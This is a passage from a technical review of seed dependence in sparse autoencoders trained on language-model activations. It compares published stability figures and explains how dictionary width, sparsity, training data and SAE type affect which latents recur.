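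One of these latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine of 0.10 with it and a vague explanation about characters inside longer words. Another latent responded to definite articles and similar words in legal and formal text and scored 0.91, and its partner had a cosine of 0.27 with it. Paulo and Belrose chose these examples for the contrast between the two scores, so they don't show how common such latents are.

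Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can get high scores on a similar test, even though their latents don't recur. So when an interpretable latent appears in only one run, its score can't distinguish a real feature that the other runs missed from a pattern in the text that any network would pass along.

### Ninety-six seeds on GPT-2

Nine runs can show that latents differ in how often they recur, but they give only a rough estimate of each latent's recurrence rate. The 96 TopK SAEs from Gerasimov and colleagues give a much finer estimate. Each SAE uses $k=64$, reads the residual stream at layer 7, and was trained on 1 billion tokens of web text.

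On average, about three quarters of one run's latents had a decoder match in another run (mean reappearance probability 0.75). About 52% of latents were stable and about 10% were unstable.

The remaining 38% of latents fall in between. They must reappear in about 60% of runs on average for the overall mean to be 0.75. A two-seed comparison is least reliable for these latents, because the set that reappears depends on which second seed is used.

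Lim and colleagues covered more models with fewer seeds. They used $k=64$ and counted a latent as stable only if it had a match in both other runs. After 1 billion training tokens, 64.2% of latents were stable on Pythia-70M and 67.2% on Pythia-160M. On Pythia-410M and GPT-2 Small, where they stopped at 500 million tokens, 56.2% and 57.2% were stable.

### How the overlap moves with the settings

In each experiment below, the researchers change one setting for all runs and measure agreement again, so the runs being compared still differ only in their seed. Except where noted, the last column gives the share of latents that were stable by each paper's own definition.

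| Setting | Model and source | Values | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ | GPT-2 Small, layer 7 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 32, 48, 64, 80 | 62%, 56%, 52%, 50% |
| $k$ | Pythia-70M, layer 3 (Lim and colleagues) | 64, 128, 256 | 64%, 56%, 3% |
| Width | GPT-2 Small, layer 10 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 16,384; 32,768; 65,536 | 48%, 47%, 43% |
| Width | Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 (same) | same three | 68%, 63%, 51% |
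| Width | Pythia-160M, layer 4 (same) | same three | 42%, 56%, 63% |
| Width | Pythia-160M, layer 7 (same) | same three | 51%, 57%, 32% |
| Layer | GPT-2 Small, width 16,384 (same) | 4, 7, 10 | 34%, 45%, 48% |
| Layer | Gemma 2 2B, width 16,384 (same) | 7, 12, 18 | 65%, 56%, 68% |
| Activation function | GPT-2 Small, layer 7, about 60 active latents (same) | ReLU-L1, JumpReLU, TopK | 81%, 62%, 52% |
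| Training tokens | GPT-2 Small, layer 7 (same) | 10 million to 10 billion | rises throughout, ever more slowly; unstable share levels off near 8% |
| Training tokens | Pythia-70M, layer 3 (Lim and colleagues) | 50 million, 1 billion | 15%, 76%, leaving out latents that matched in only one of the two other runs |

Differences of a few points between rows mean little. Gerasimov and colleagues report two sets of figures for GPT-2 layer 7 at width 16,384. In their comparison of SAE types, 52% of latents are stable and 10% are unstable. In their comparison of models and layers, 45% are stable and 8% are unstable. They don't explain the difference.

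**Active latents.** The clearest trend, found by Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues, is that TopK SAEs agree less across seeds as $k$ grows. On GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 lowered the share of stable latents by 12 percentage points and raised explained variance from 0.862 to 0.902. The trend probably doesn't continue down to very small $k$. In *Position*, an earlier version of their paper on PW-MCC, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) used synthetic data where each input combined exactly eight true directions. They recovered the directions best at $k=8$, and recovery fell off faster when $k$ was too small than when it was too large. Real activations have no known correct $k$, and the values tried on GPT-2 may all be too large.

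In the experiment of Lim and colleagues, the stable share drops far more sharply at $k=256$ than anywhere else in the table. At the two smaller values of $k$, it climbed steeply during training and then levelled off, but at 256 it stayed near zero from 50 million tokens to 1 billion. Pythia-70M's activation vectors have only 512 entries, so this SAE uses one active latent for every two entries, which is barely sparse. By the end of training, 69% of its latents were dead, against 0.2% at $k=64$ and 1.4% at $k=128$.

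Lim and colleagues argue that dead latents don't explain the collapse, since only about 16% of the latents that passed their activity minimum were stable. They also set a separate cosine cutoff for each $k$, based on how similar unrelated directions are in those dictionaries. This raised the match rate at $k=256$ to between 13% and 15%, still far below the 66% to 84% at the smaller values. So the surviving latents do disagree across seeds. But a run in which two thirds of the latents die may have another problem, such as a learning rate better suited to small $k$, that could also affect the survivors. The drop from $k=64$ to $k=128$ fits the other studies. The drop to 3% comes from one model and three seeds, and would need to be replicated elsewhere to show that it is a general property of large $k$.

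Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary gets wider. Gerasimov and colleagues found a more mixed pattern when they tested three layers in each of three models. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowered the stable share in seven of the nine cases and raised it in the other two. On layer 4 of Pythia-160M, the stable share rose by more than 20 percentage points. The strangest result is on layer 7 of the same model, where the unstable share jumped from 10% at 32,768 latents to 47% at 65,536. Gerasimov and colleagues note that some Pythia settings don't follow the general pattern, but they don't explain why.

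Paulo and Belrose also report that smaller models tend to have more shared latents, but the comparison between GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma 2 2B shows the opposite. At each of the three dictionary widths, Gemma's least stable layer had a larger share of stable latents than GPT-2's most stable layer. This may be partly because Gemma's activation vectors have three times as many dimensions, so a dictionary with the same number of latents is smaller relative to the space. Whatever the reason, the 30% for Llama doesn't establish that sharing falls steadily as models get larger.

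On GPT-2, the stable share rises with depth, while the unstable share falls from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. Gemma's unstable share also falls with depth, but its stable share dips in the middle layers. On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers and less in the early and last layers. They also found that MLP latents overlapped more than residual-stream latents on GPT-2 and on SmolLM, a family of small open models, but not on Pythia.

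Longer training reduces the share of unstable latents, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same SAE on budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly at first, then levelled off near 8%. At their standard budget of 1 billion tokens, it was 10% by one of their two figures and 8% by the other, so ten times as much training reduced it by two points at most. The stable share was still rising slowly at the end. The unstable share should have kept falling if unstable latents were just latents that hadn't finished training.

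Song and colleagues trained on only 500 million tokens, and the agreement between some of their SAEs was still rising when training stopped. Their Gated SAEs, a ReLU variant that computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, were more consistent than their BatchTopK SAEs early in training but less consistent later. A comparison of SAE types may therefore rank them differently after a short run than after a long one.

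### Stability against reconstruction

In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, ReLU-L1 SAEs are far more stable than TopK SAEs but reconstruct the activations less well. All the SAEs below have 16,384 latents and are trained on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. HierarchicalTopK is a TopK variant that trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
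|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU-L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU-L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

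With a little over 60 active latents, the ReLU-L1 SAE leaves 17% of the variance unexplained and the TopK SAE leaves 11%. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a clear trade-off between stability and reconstruction.

The trade-off also involves sparsity, as you can see by comparing rows with about the same explained variance. The ReLU-L1 SAE with 91 active latents reconstructs about as well as the TopK SAE with 32 and is more stable (76% against 62%), but it uses nearly three times as many latents on each token, which makes each token's code harder to read. JumpReLU with 93 active latents matches TopK with 80 on explained variance. With only 13 more active latents per token, it has ten percentage points more stable latents and a third as many unstable ones.

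JumpReLU's stable share barely changes as the number of active latents, $k$, triples, whereas TopK's drops steadily. BatchTopK gives almost exactly the same figures as TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues take these results as a sign that the fixed budget of active latents is the main source of the seed dependence, and that it matters little whether the budget applies to each token or to a whole batch.

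Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they trained seven SAE types on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and scored them by PW-MCC. TopK and BatchTopK scored highest, with TopK at about 0.80, and the standard ReLU SAE scored lower. Song and colleagues also attribute Paulo and Belrose's 30% overlap to standard SAEs, but it came from TopK SAEs, so the two papers disagree more than this description suggests.

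Several differences could produce the reversal, and the most likely is how each study's training recipe handles rarely active latents. Song and colleagues report that their standard SAE had many more latents in the lowest activity bins. These latents were not very similar to their partners, which lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues use an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents, and their ReLU-L1 dictionaries had almost no unstable latents, so they presumably had few dead ones. The ranking of ReLU-L1 may therefore depend mostly on whether training keeps its latents from dying.

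Song and colleagues also didn't hold sparsity or reconstruction equal across SAE types in their sweep. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs more dependent on the seed even when they controlled for sparsity.

Song and colleagues' theoretical argument for TopK relies on conditions that real activations don't meet. They argue that an SAE with exactly $k$ active latents and no reconstruction error should learn a unique dictionary, and they support this with synthetic data that has 16 true directions, three of them active at a time. TopK, with $k$ set to the true number of active directions, reached a similarity of 0.97 to the true directions, and the standard SAE reached 0.63. On GPT-2, the TopK SAEs above leave around a tenth of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows how many directions are active on a token or whether that number varies between tokens.

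Two groups have found ReLU-L1 more stable on language model activations, one of them with 95 comparison runs, and Braun and colleagues had already seen good agreement for ReLU-L1. Together, these results are stronger evidence than a single ranking by PW-MCC. ReLU-L1 still isn't necessarily the better choice overall, because the extra stability comes with worse reconstruction or many more active latents.

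### Why 30%, 42%, 0.75 and 0.80 are compatible

The headline figures from these papers seem to disagree badly. Most of the disagreement goes away once you look at what each one counts.

| Source | Dictionary | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3.1 8B, 131,000 latents | same partner in one other run by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
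| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, 16,384 latents | decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in one other run, averaged over 95 runs | 0.75 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | same | the same match in at least 91 of 95 runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 latents | decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in both of two other runs | 64% |
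| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | average cosine of the best one-to-one pairs | about 0.80 |

The 0.80 is an average cosine, but Song and colleagues also sorted the matched pairs of two TopK dictionaries by cosine, and 13,640 of the 16,383 pairs (83%) were above 0.58. The share above 0.7 must be somewhat lower, which would put it near the 0.75 from GPT-2. Lim and colleagues report both kinds of figure for the same setting. On Pythia-70M, the average cosine between a latent and its best match in another seed was 0.79, and 64% of latents were stable.

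The figures from Gerasimov and colleagues and from Lim and colleagues are also consistent. If 52% of latents reappear almost always, 10% almost never and the remaining 38% about 60% of the time, then around 65% would have a match in both of two randomly chosen runs. The stable group contributes about 51 points. The middle group contributes at least $0.38\times0.6^2$, or about 14 points, and more if its latents differ a lot in how often they reappear. The measured share was 64% on Pythia-70M and 57% on GPT-2 Small, at a neighbouring layer and with half the training.

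The gap between 42% and 0.75 is harder to explain. Differences in width and model don't fully explain it, because Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M and found that, at layer 7, 57% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs. Pairs of those runs must therefore share an average of at least 54% of their latents, well above 42%.

The stricter rule used by Paulo and Belrose must account for part of the remaining gap, but it's unclear how much. Latents with different encoder and decoder partners usually had low cosines anyway, so a rule based only on the decoder would have rejected most of them too. Requiring the encoder rows to also reach a cosine of 0.7 may remove more. The two studies also trained on different text, for different lengths of time, and at different points in the model (the MLP output in one and the residual stream in the other).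 Paulo and Belrose published their SAEs, so scoring the same files on decoder cosine alone would show how much the rule matters.

The 30% and 42% figures come from the same rule, so the difference between them reflects the dictionaries and the models. The early figure of over 90% comes from a different type of SAE. For a TopK SAE with 16,000 to 32,000 latents on a small model, a fair summary is that between half and three quarters of the latents will have a close decoder match in another run. For very wide dictionaries on large models, the only figure here is the 30%.

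### What a shared data order hides

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all fixed the data order. Gerasimov and colleagues did so by giving every run the same seed for drawing from a buffer of 262,144 activations.

Using the same data order for both runs makes for a clean experiment, but it probably also makes them more alike than two runs by different people would be. Suppose a stretch of the training data contains many legal citations. With a shared order, both dictionaries train on that stretch at the same step, and it pushes both in the same direction. With different orders, one would train on it early and the other late, after different latents had already formed. Lim and colleagues suspect that the shared order helped raise the average best-match cosine between their seeds, which ranged from 0.75 to 0.80 across their four models, but none of the three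 studies tested this.

All 96 runs trained on the same billion tokens, a small sample of the web that will contain oddities such as a page template repeated thousands of times. A latent that responds to that template could turn up in every run and count as stable. A reappearance probability of 0.95 therefore means that a latent is likely to survive new initial weights, but it doesn't show that the latent would survive a fresh sample of text from the same source.

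Separating these effects would take two more sets of runs, one with the initial weights fixed and the data order changed, and one with both changed. Each run would need no more compute than those above. Until someone does this, the published stable shares are best treated as upper limits for anyone who retrains an SAE from its description, because that person usually has neither the original initial weights nor the original data order.

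## How much is shared when the settings or data change

Two published dictionaries rarely differ only in their seed. One may be twice as wide as the other, keep twice as many latents active, or be trained on different text. If they overlap poorly, the seed or any of these differences could be the reason.

### Splitting and absorption

Widening a dictionary often replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. This is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters) became three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one of the Gemma Scope dictionaries had separate latents for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Splits like this were more common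 in sparser dictionaries.

Splitting lowers the match rate, because one-to-one matching leaves at least one of the narrow latents without a proper match, but it doesn't make the dictionary much harder to interpret. Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues identified, is worse for interpretation, because a latent can look like a clean detector for a concept and still miss some cases of it.

An experiment on synthetic data built from four perpendicular features shows how this happens. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. In a second version of the data, feature 1 appeared only when feature 0 did, just as the token "short" always starts with S. The latent for feature 0 then stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 added both features' directions to the reconstruction.

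This lowers the sparsity penalty. Let $d_0$ and $d_1$ be the two directions, each present at strength 1. With a separate latent for each, an input that contains both needs two active latents with a total activation of 2. If the second latent instead writes $(d_0+d_1)/\sqrt2$, it can perfectly reconstruct the input on its own with an activation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, provided that the first latent stays off.

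Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected tokens that start with "S" with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The decoder column of this second latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but the latent activated about five times as strongly as the first would have, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Zeroing the second latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from it.

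Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, and the rate rose with width and with sparsity. Two dictionaries with different settings can therefore both contain a "starts with S" latent, but with different exceptions. Decoder cosine won't reveal this, because in the synthetic example the parent latent's decoder column is the same with or without absorption. Its encoder row does change, so a rule that also compares encoders, like the one Paulo and Belrose use, might detect the difference. The child latent's decoder cosine with its unabsorbed version is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$, which just passes a 0.7 cutoff but would fail if feature 0 were slightly stronger.

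### What a wider dictionary adds

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a wide dictionary contains the same information as a narrow one, only split into finer pieces. They "stitched" SAEs together by adding the contribution of a latent from a larger SAE to the output of a smaller one, then measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the combined output overshoots.

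The stitching experiments used eight SAEs with an L1 penalty, all trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Trying every combination of latents was infeasible, so the latents were sorted into two groups by decoder cosine similarity. A latent in the larger SAE counts as "novel" if its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7, and as a "reconstruction" latent otherwise. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the work by Bussmann and Leask, gives the counts for adding each latent of a 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE.

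| Latents in the larger SAE | Lower the error | Raise the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

Nearly all the novel latents lowered the error, and adding all 657 cut it by almost 10%. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary, with cosines of 0.35 or less, covered words such as "suggest" and "surely", so the smaller dictionary was missing some content altogether. The cosine cutoff is less reliable for the latents above it, because about a third of those also lowered the error. Bussmann and Leask call the choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. On two Gemma Scope SAEs, Leask and colleagues found that the two groups separated nearer 0.4, so a fixed cutoff doesn't mean the same thing for every model.

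Leask and colleagues found that only 57% of the latents in an SAE with 1,536 latents had a match (cosine similarity above 0.7) in an SAE with 768. Seed dependence can't explain most of the unmatched latents, because 94% of latents had a match when they compared SAEs of the same size. But those SAEs were trained on GPT-2 with an L1 penalty, and such SAEs agree unusually well across seeds. The same comparison would be much harder to interpret with TopK SAEs, where a quarter or more of the latents may lack a match in a run that differs only in its seed.

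Reconstruction latents can't simply be added, but they can replace their counterparts. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents, one from each SAE, whose cosine similarity was above the cutoff, and swapped each connected group as a unit. Most swaps raised the error a little, and almost all lowered L0, because the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents. By adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest, they could move step by step from one SAE to the next larger one.

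In some of these groups, a single latent in the larger SAE was close to several latents in the smaller one, which looked more like combining than splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, and use only one for the same square. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even though it has no latent for "blue".

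To find out how common this is, they trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder columns of one GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 latents, of which about four were active per column. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the columns, whereas four directions picked from 2,304 can capture only about 8% of a random vector in 768 dimensions. Given only the explanations of a latent's meta-latents, a language model chose the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

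The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. This supports the view that many latents in a wide dictionary are combinations of latents from a narrower one. However, 45% of the variance remains unexplained, and the test covered only one SAE on a small model. Leask and colleagues conclude that narrow dictionaries are incomplete and wide ones aren't made of basic units, so they recommend choosing a width to suit the task.

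### Too few or too many active latents

The sparsity setting affects how many latents are active and also which directions they learn. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this on synthetic activations, where they knew the true directions and the true L0. Their simplest case had five features, with two active per input on average, and feature 0 tended to appear alongside each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they initialized an SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up some of feature 0.

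An SAE with too few active latents cannot represent every feature in its input. If feature 0 usually occurs with feature 3, adding a little of feature 0 to the latent for feature 3 lowers the average error. When the features tended not to occur together, the latents contained a negative amount of the other feature instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of Harry Potter because the two rarely occur together.

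These mistakes lower the reconstruction loss. In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, they trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with the correct dictionary held to the same L0. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct dictionary, so a researcher who picked the SAE with the best reconstruction at that sparsity would reject the correct one. They also prove that, below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss, so training would not settle there from any initial weights. Since the correlations in the data determine how the features are mixed, SAEs trained from different seeds could well make the same mistakes and agree with one another.

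Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents, but many others were still correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training still found the right features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 did not fully recover.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require it. Latents that have picked up the same features should point in more similar directions, so they averaged the absolute cosine over all pairs of latents within one dictionary of $h$ latents:

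$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(d_i,d_j)|$$

In the synthetic data, this measure was lowest at the true L0. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using three seeds for each L0. In both models the measure rose sharply once L0 fell much below 200. Classifiers restricted to a few latents also did best, on average over more than 100 tasks, at an L0 of around 200. On Gemma the measure was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 above 200, so it is better for ruling out an L0 that is too low than for finding the best one.

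This result is in some tension with the finding that TopK dictionaries trained from different seeds agree less as more latents are allowed to be active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most published SAEs have an L0 that is too low. If they are right, the settings that give the most repeatable dictionaries may also give latents that mix several features.

The case for an L0 of 200 isn't settled, however. In Gemma Scope SAEs for the same Gemma model, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. They warn against inferring a single best L0 from these results, which varied from letter to letter. There may not be a single best L0, since at 750 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that the setting was too high for some latents and too low for others.

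### How much data the SAE sees

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. It applies Paulo and Belrose's matching rule and reports the share of latents that pass the first condition, which is that matching by encoder and matching by decoder give the same partner, and the share that pass the whole rule.

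| Model | SAE type | Same partner at 5M, 25M, 50M | Shared at 5M, 25M, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 76%, 83%, 85% | 28%, 41%, 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 67%, 80%, 83% | 2%, 17%, 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 70%, 79%, 82% | 19%, 25%, 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 66%, 81%, 85% | 1%, 9%, 18% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 74%, 78%, 80% | 24%, 29%, 32% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 47%, 65%, 69% | 2%, 8%, 15% |

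Reconstruction converged much sooner. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of the language model's predictive performance survives when the SAE's output replaces the real activations, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. For BatchTopK on Gemma, the reference scored only 0.007 higher than SAEs trained on 5 million tokens and 0.002 higher than those trained on 50 million. A dictionary can therefore match the reference almost exactly on this measure while sharing under a third of its latents. More data didn't improve every measure, since the ReLU SAEs trained on 5 million tokens on Gemma had less absorption than the reference.

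The comparison between SAE types is less informative because the SAEs weren't equally sparse. The BatchTopK SAEs had 80 or 160 active latents per token. A ReLU SAE on Gemma with 16,384 latents had nearly 1,300 when trained with the weakest sparsity penalty in the sweep, so it was barely sparse.

The table most likely compares runs with the same seed, and so the same initial weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs of matched latents from the 5-million-token SAE and its reference, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both files (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). If the initial weights were independent, the chance of any one latent matching at the same index would be at most 1 in 16,384. A new seed would probably have given lower figures.

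A shared starting point could also inflate the "same partner" column. For latent 2782, the average of the encoder and decoder cosines between the two runs was below 0.2. In one run it responds to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, and in the other to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. Both the encoder and decoder pairings still matched it with the latent of the same number in the other run. This could happen if the encoder row and decoder column each kept a trace of a common starting direction, even though the two runs learned different features. If many pairs are like this one, 67% agreement on partners is weak evidence of shared features. The column for shared latents is much less likely to be inflated, since a faint trace won't produce a cosine of 0.7.

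It's also unclear how much of the effect is due to the amount of data and how much to the number of training steps. Ghosh and colleagues say that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed across budgets and that training used each selected activation once. Those two claims are hard to reconcile, because at their batch size of 2,048, 500 million activations last for about 244,000 steps and 5 million for about 2,400. If the smaller runs took fewer steps, the 2% overlap reflects an SAE that had barely begun training. A run that went through the same 5 million activations 100 times would separate the effect of less data from that of fewer steps.

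### Which text the activations come from

An SAE learns only from the activations its training text produces. If that text contains no computer code, the SAE has no examples of code to learn from, and the latents it might have used for code will probably represent finer distinctions within the text it does have.

An informal comparison on GPT-2 Small suggests that the training data matters more than most settings. A latent counted as matched if its decoder cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the other run passed a cutoff. Two runs on the same corpus with different seeds matched on about 55% of latents at a width of 12,288. Runs on different corpora matched on far fewer, from 6% between RedPajama and TinyStories (a collection of simple children's stories) to 29% between the Pile and RedPajama (both broad mixtures of text). Even so, SAEs trained on one corpus reconstructed activations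 from the others reasonably well.

On web text, changing the SAE type from TopK to BatchTopK gave a match of 54%, changing it to JumpReLU gave 57%, and changing $k$ from 16 to 32 gave 55%. Changing only the seed gave about the same match, so these results are no evidence that either setting had an effect. Changing $k$ from 16 to 64 gave 43%, which may be a real effect. With so few runs per condition, only the drop between corpora is large enough to take seriously, and its exact size could easily change with other seeds.

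The way activations are selected from a single corpus also affects the dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens on Gemma, farthest-point sampling chose activations whose average norm was 29% larger than in the full stream, while random selection left the average unchanged. SAEs trained on the farthest-point samples reconstructed less well, but in 79% of matched comparisons they scored higher on a test of how well a written description predicts when a latent is active. Many training recipes drop activations with unusually large norms, which could plausibly shift a dictionary in a similar way, so a description of the training data should mention any such filter.

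### Several seeds at each setting

To tell a seed effect from a setting effect, you need several seeds at each setting. For example, to test whether changing L0 from 50 to 100 changes the dictionary, you could train with three seeds at each value, keep everything else fixed, and compute the overlap for all 15 pairs of runs.

| Pairs of runs | Number | What differs | Overlap (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
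| Both at L0 = 50 | 3 | seed | 0.75 |
| Both at L0 = 100 | 3 | seed | 0.65 |
| One at each, same seed | 3 | L0 | 0.68 |
| One at each, different seeds | 6 | seed and L0 | 0.50 |

If L0 made no difference, a pair with different seeds would overlap equally whether or not its L0 values matched. The effect of the setting is therefore the average overlap within settings minus the overlap between settings, using only pairs with different seeds:

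$$\Delta=\tfrac12\,(W_{50}+W_{100})-X$$

Here $W_{50}$ and $W_{100}$ are the first two overlaps in the table and $X$ is the last, so $\Delta=0.70-0.50=0.20$. The gap between 0.68 and 0.50 measures how much a shared seed inflates the agreement between settings.

If you had trained only one run at each L0, you would have measured an overlap of 0.68 or 0.50, depending on whether you reused the seed. You couldn't have interpreted either number without knowing the overlap between runs at the same L0. For example, you would also measure 0.50 if L0 had no effect and runs at the same L0 overlapped by 0.50.

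The same runs can also be used to classify individual latents. If a latent from one L0 = 50 run recurs in the other runs at 50 but in none at 100, it probably depends on the setting. If it is also missing from the other runs at 50, it depends on the seed. With only two other runs at the same setting, many latents will be misclassified by chance, so a claim about a particular latent needs more seeds than a claim about the average.

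Nearest-neighbour matching, reported in both directions, suits comparisons between dictionaries of different widths. A latent from the narrow dictionary has more candidates in the wide one and so is more likely to find a match, which makes the random match rate for a dictionary of the larger width the fair baseline.

Three seeds per setting is a bare minimum. Pairs of runs aren't independent, so the sensible test is to shuffle the setting labels among the runs and count how often this gives an effect as large as the real one. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. With four seeds per setting, there are 35 ways and the smallest p-value is about 0.03. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained three seeds at each L0 and used them to show the spread of their measure. Matching those dictionaries across L0 values would show how many of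 the differences between settings exceed the differences between seeds.

Ghosh and colleagues test their differences across matched SAE configurations, which shows that an effect is consistent across widths and sparsity levels but not how much the results would vary with the seed. To answer the data-budget question, they would need several seeds at both 5 million and 500 million tokens, because Lim and colleagues found on Pythia-70M that short runs agree poorly even with each other.

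## Why training runs of equal quality learn different dictionaries

Two runs that differ only in their seed minimise the same loss on the same data but learn different dictionaries. One possible explanation is that several dictionaries reach the lowest possible loss, and the seed determines which one a run finds. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, because even unlimited data and a perfect optimiser would not single out one answer. The other is that one dictionary is best but training doesn't reach it. An SAE's loss is nonconvex, with many separate valleys, so gradient descent can settle in a valley near the initial weights without finding the lowest one.

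Longer or better training could reduce the differences between runs if nonconvexity causes them, but not if several dictionaries are tied for best. A latent that fails to recur could be a training failure in the first case, or part of one of several valid descriptions in the second. Comparing the final losses of two runs doesn't show which explanation is right, because both runs could have reached local minima with equal loss while a lower minimum exists.

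### When a sparse dictionary is unique

The mathematics of sparse dictionaries is older than SAEs, and it gives conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data. The usual one involves the spark of a dictionary $D$, which is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. As *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains, if

$$\operatorname{spark}(D) > 2k$$

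then no activation has two different codes with $k$ or fewer active latents. The proof is short. If codes $f$ and $f'$ gave the same activation, then $D(f-f')=0$. The difference $f-f'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so $2k$ or fewer columns would be dependent, which the condition rules out.

This makes the code unique for a given dictionary. Song and colleagues adapt an older theorem that gives conditions under which the dictionary is unique too. For a dictionary of $m$ latents, the activations generated from a certain set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ sparse codes are enough to determine the dictionary. If two dictionaries meet the spark condition and exactly reproduce those activations, using at most $k$ active latents per activation, they are the same up to the order and scale of their columns.

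Song and colleagues use this theorem to argue for TopK. They also show that the spark condition holds if the encoder can recover every $k$-sparse code from the decoder's output, since different $k$-sparse codes must then have different outputs.

Real SAEs don't reconstruct exactly, and they train on far less data than the theorem assumes. With 16,384 latents and $k=64$, the formula gives about $10^{363}$ activations, while the GPT-2 SAEs trained on $10^9$. This shortage may not matter much, because the formula gives a sufficient number, and fewer may be enough. In the small synthetic test by Song and colleagues, with 16 latents and $k=3$, the formula gives 940,800, yet TopK SAEs recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly from 50,000 samples.

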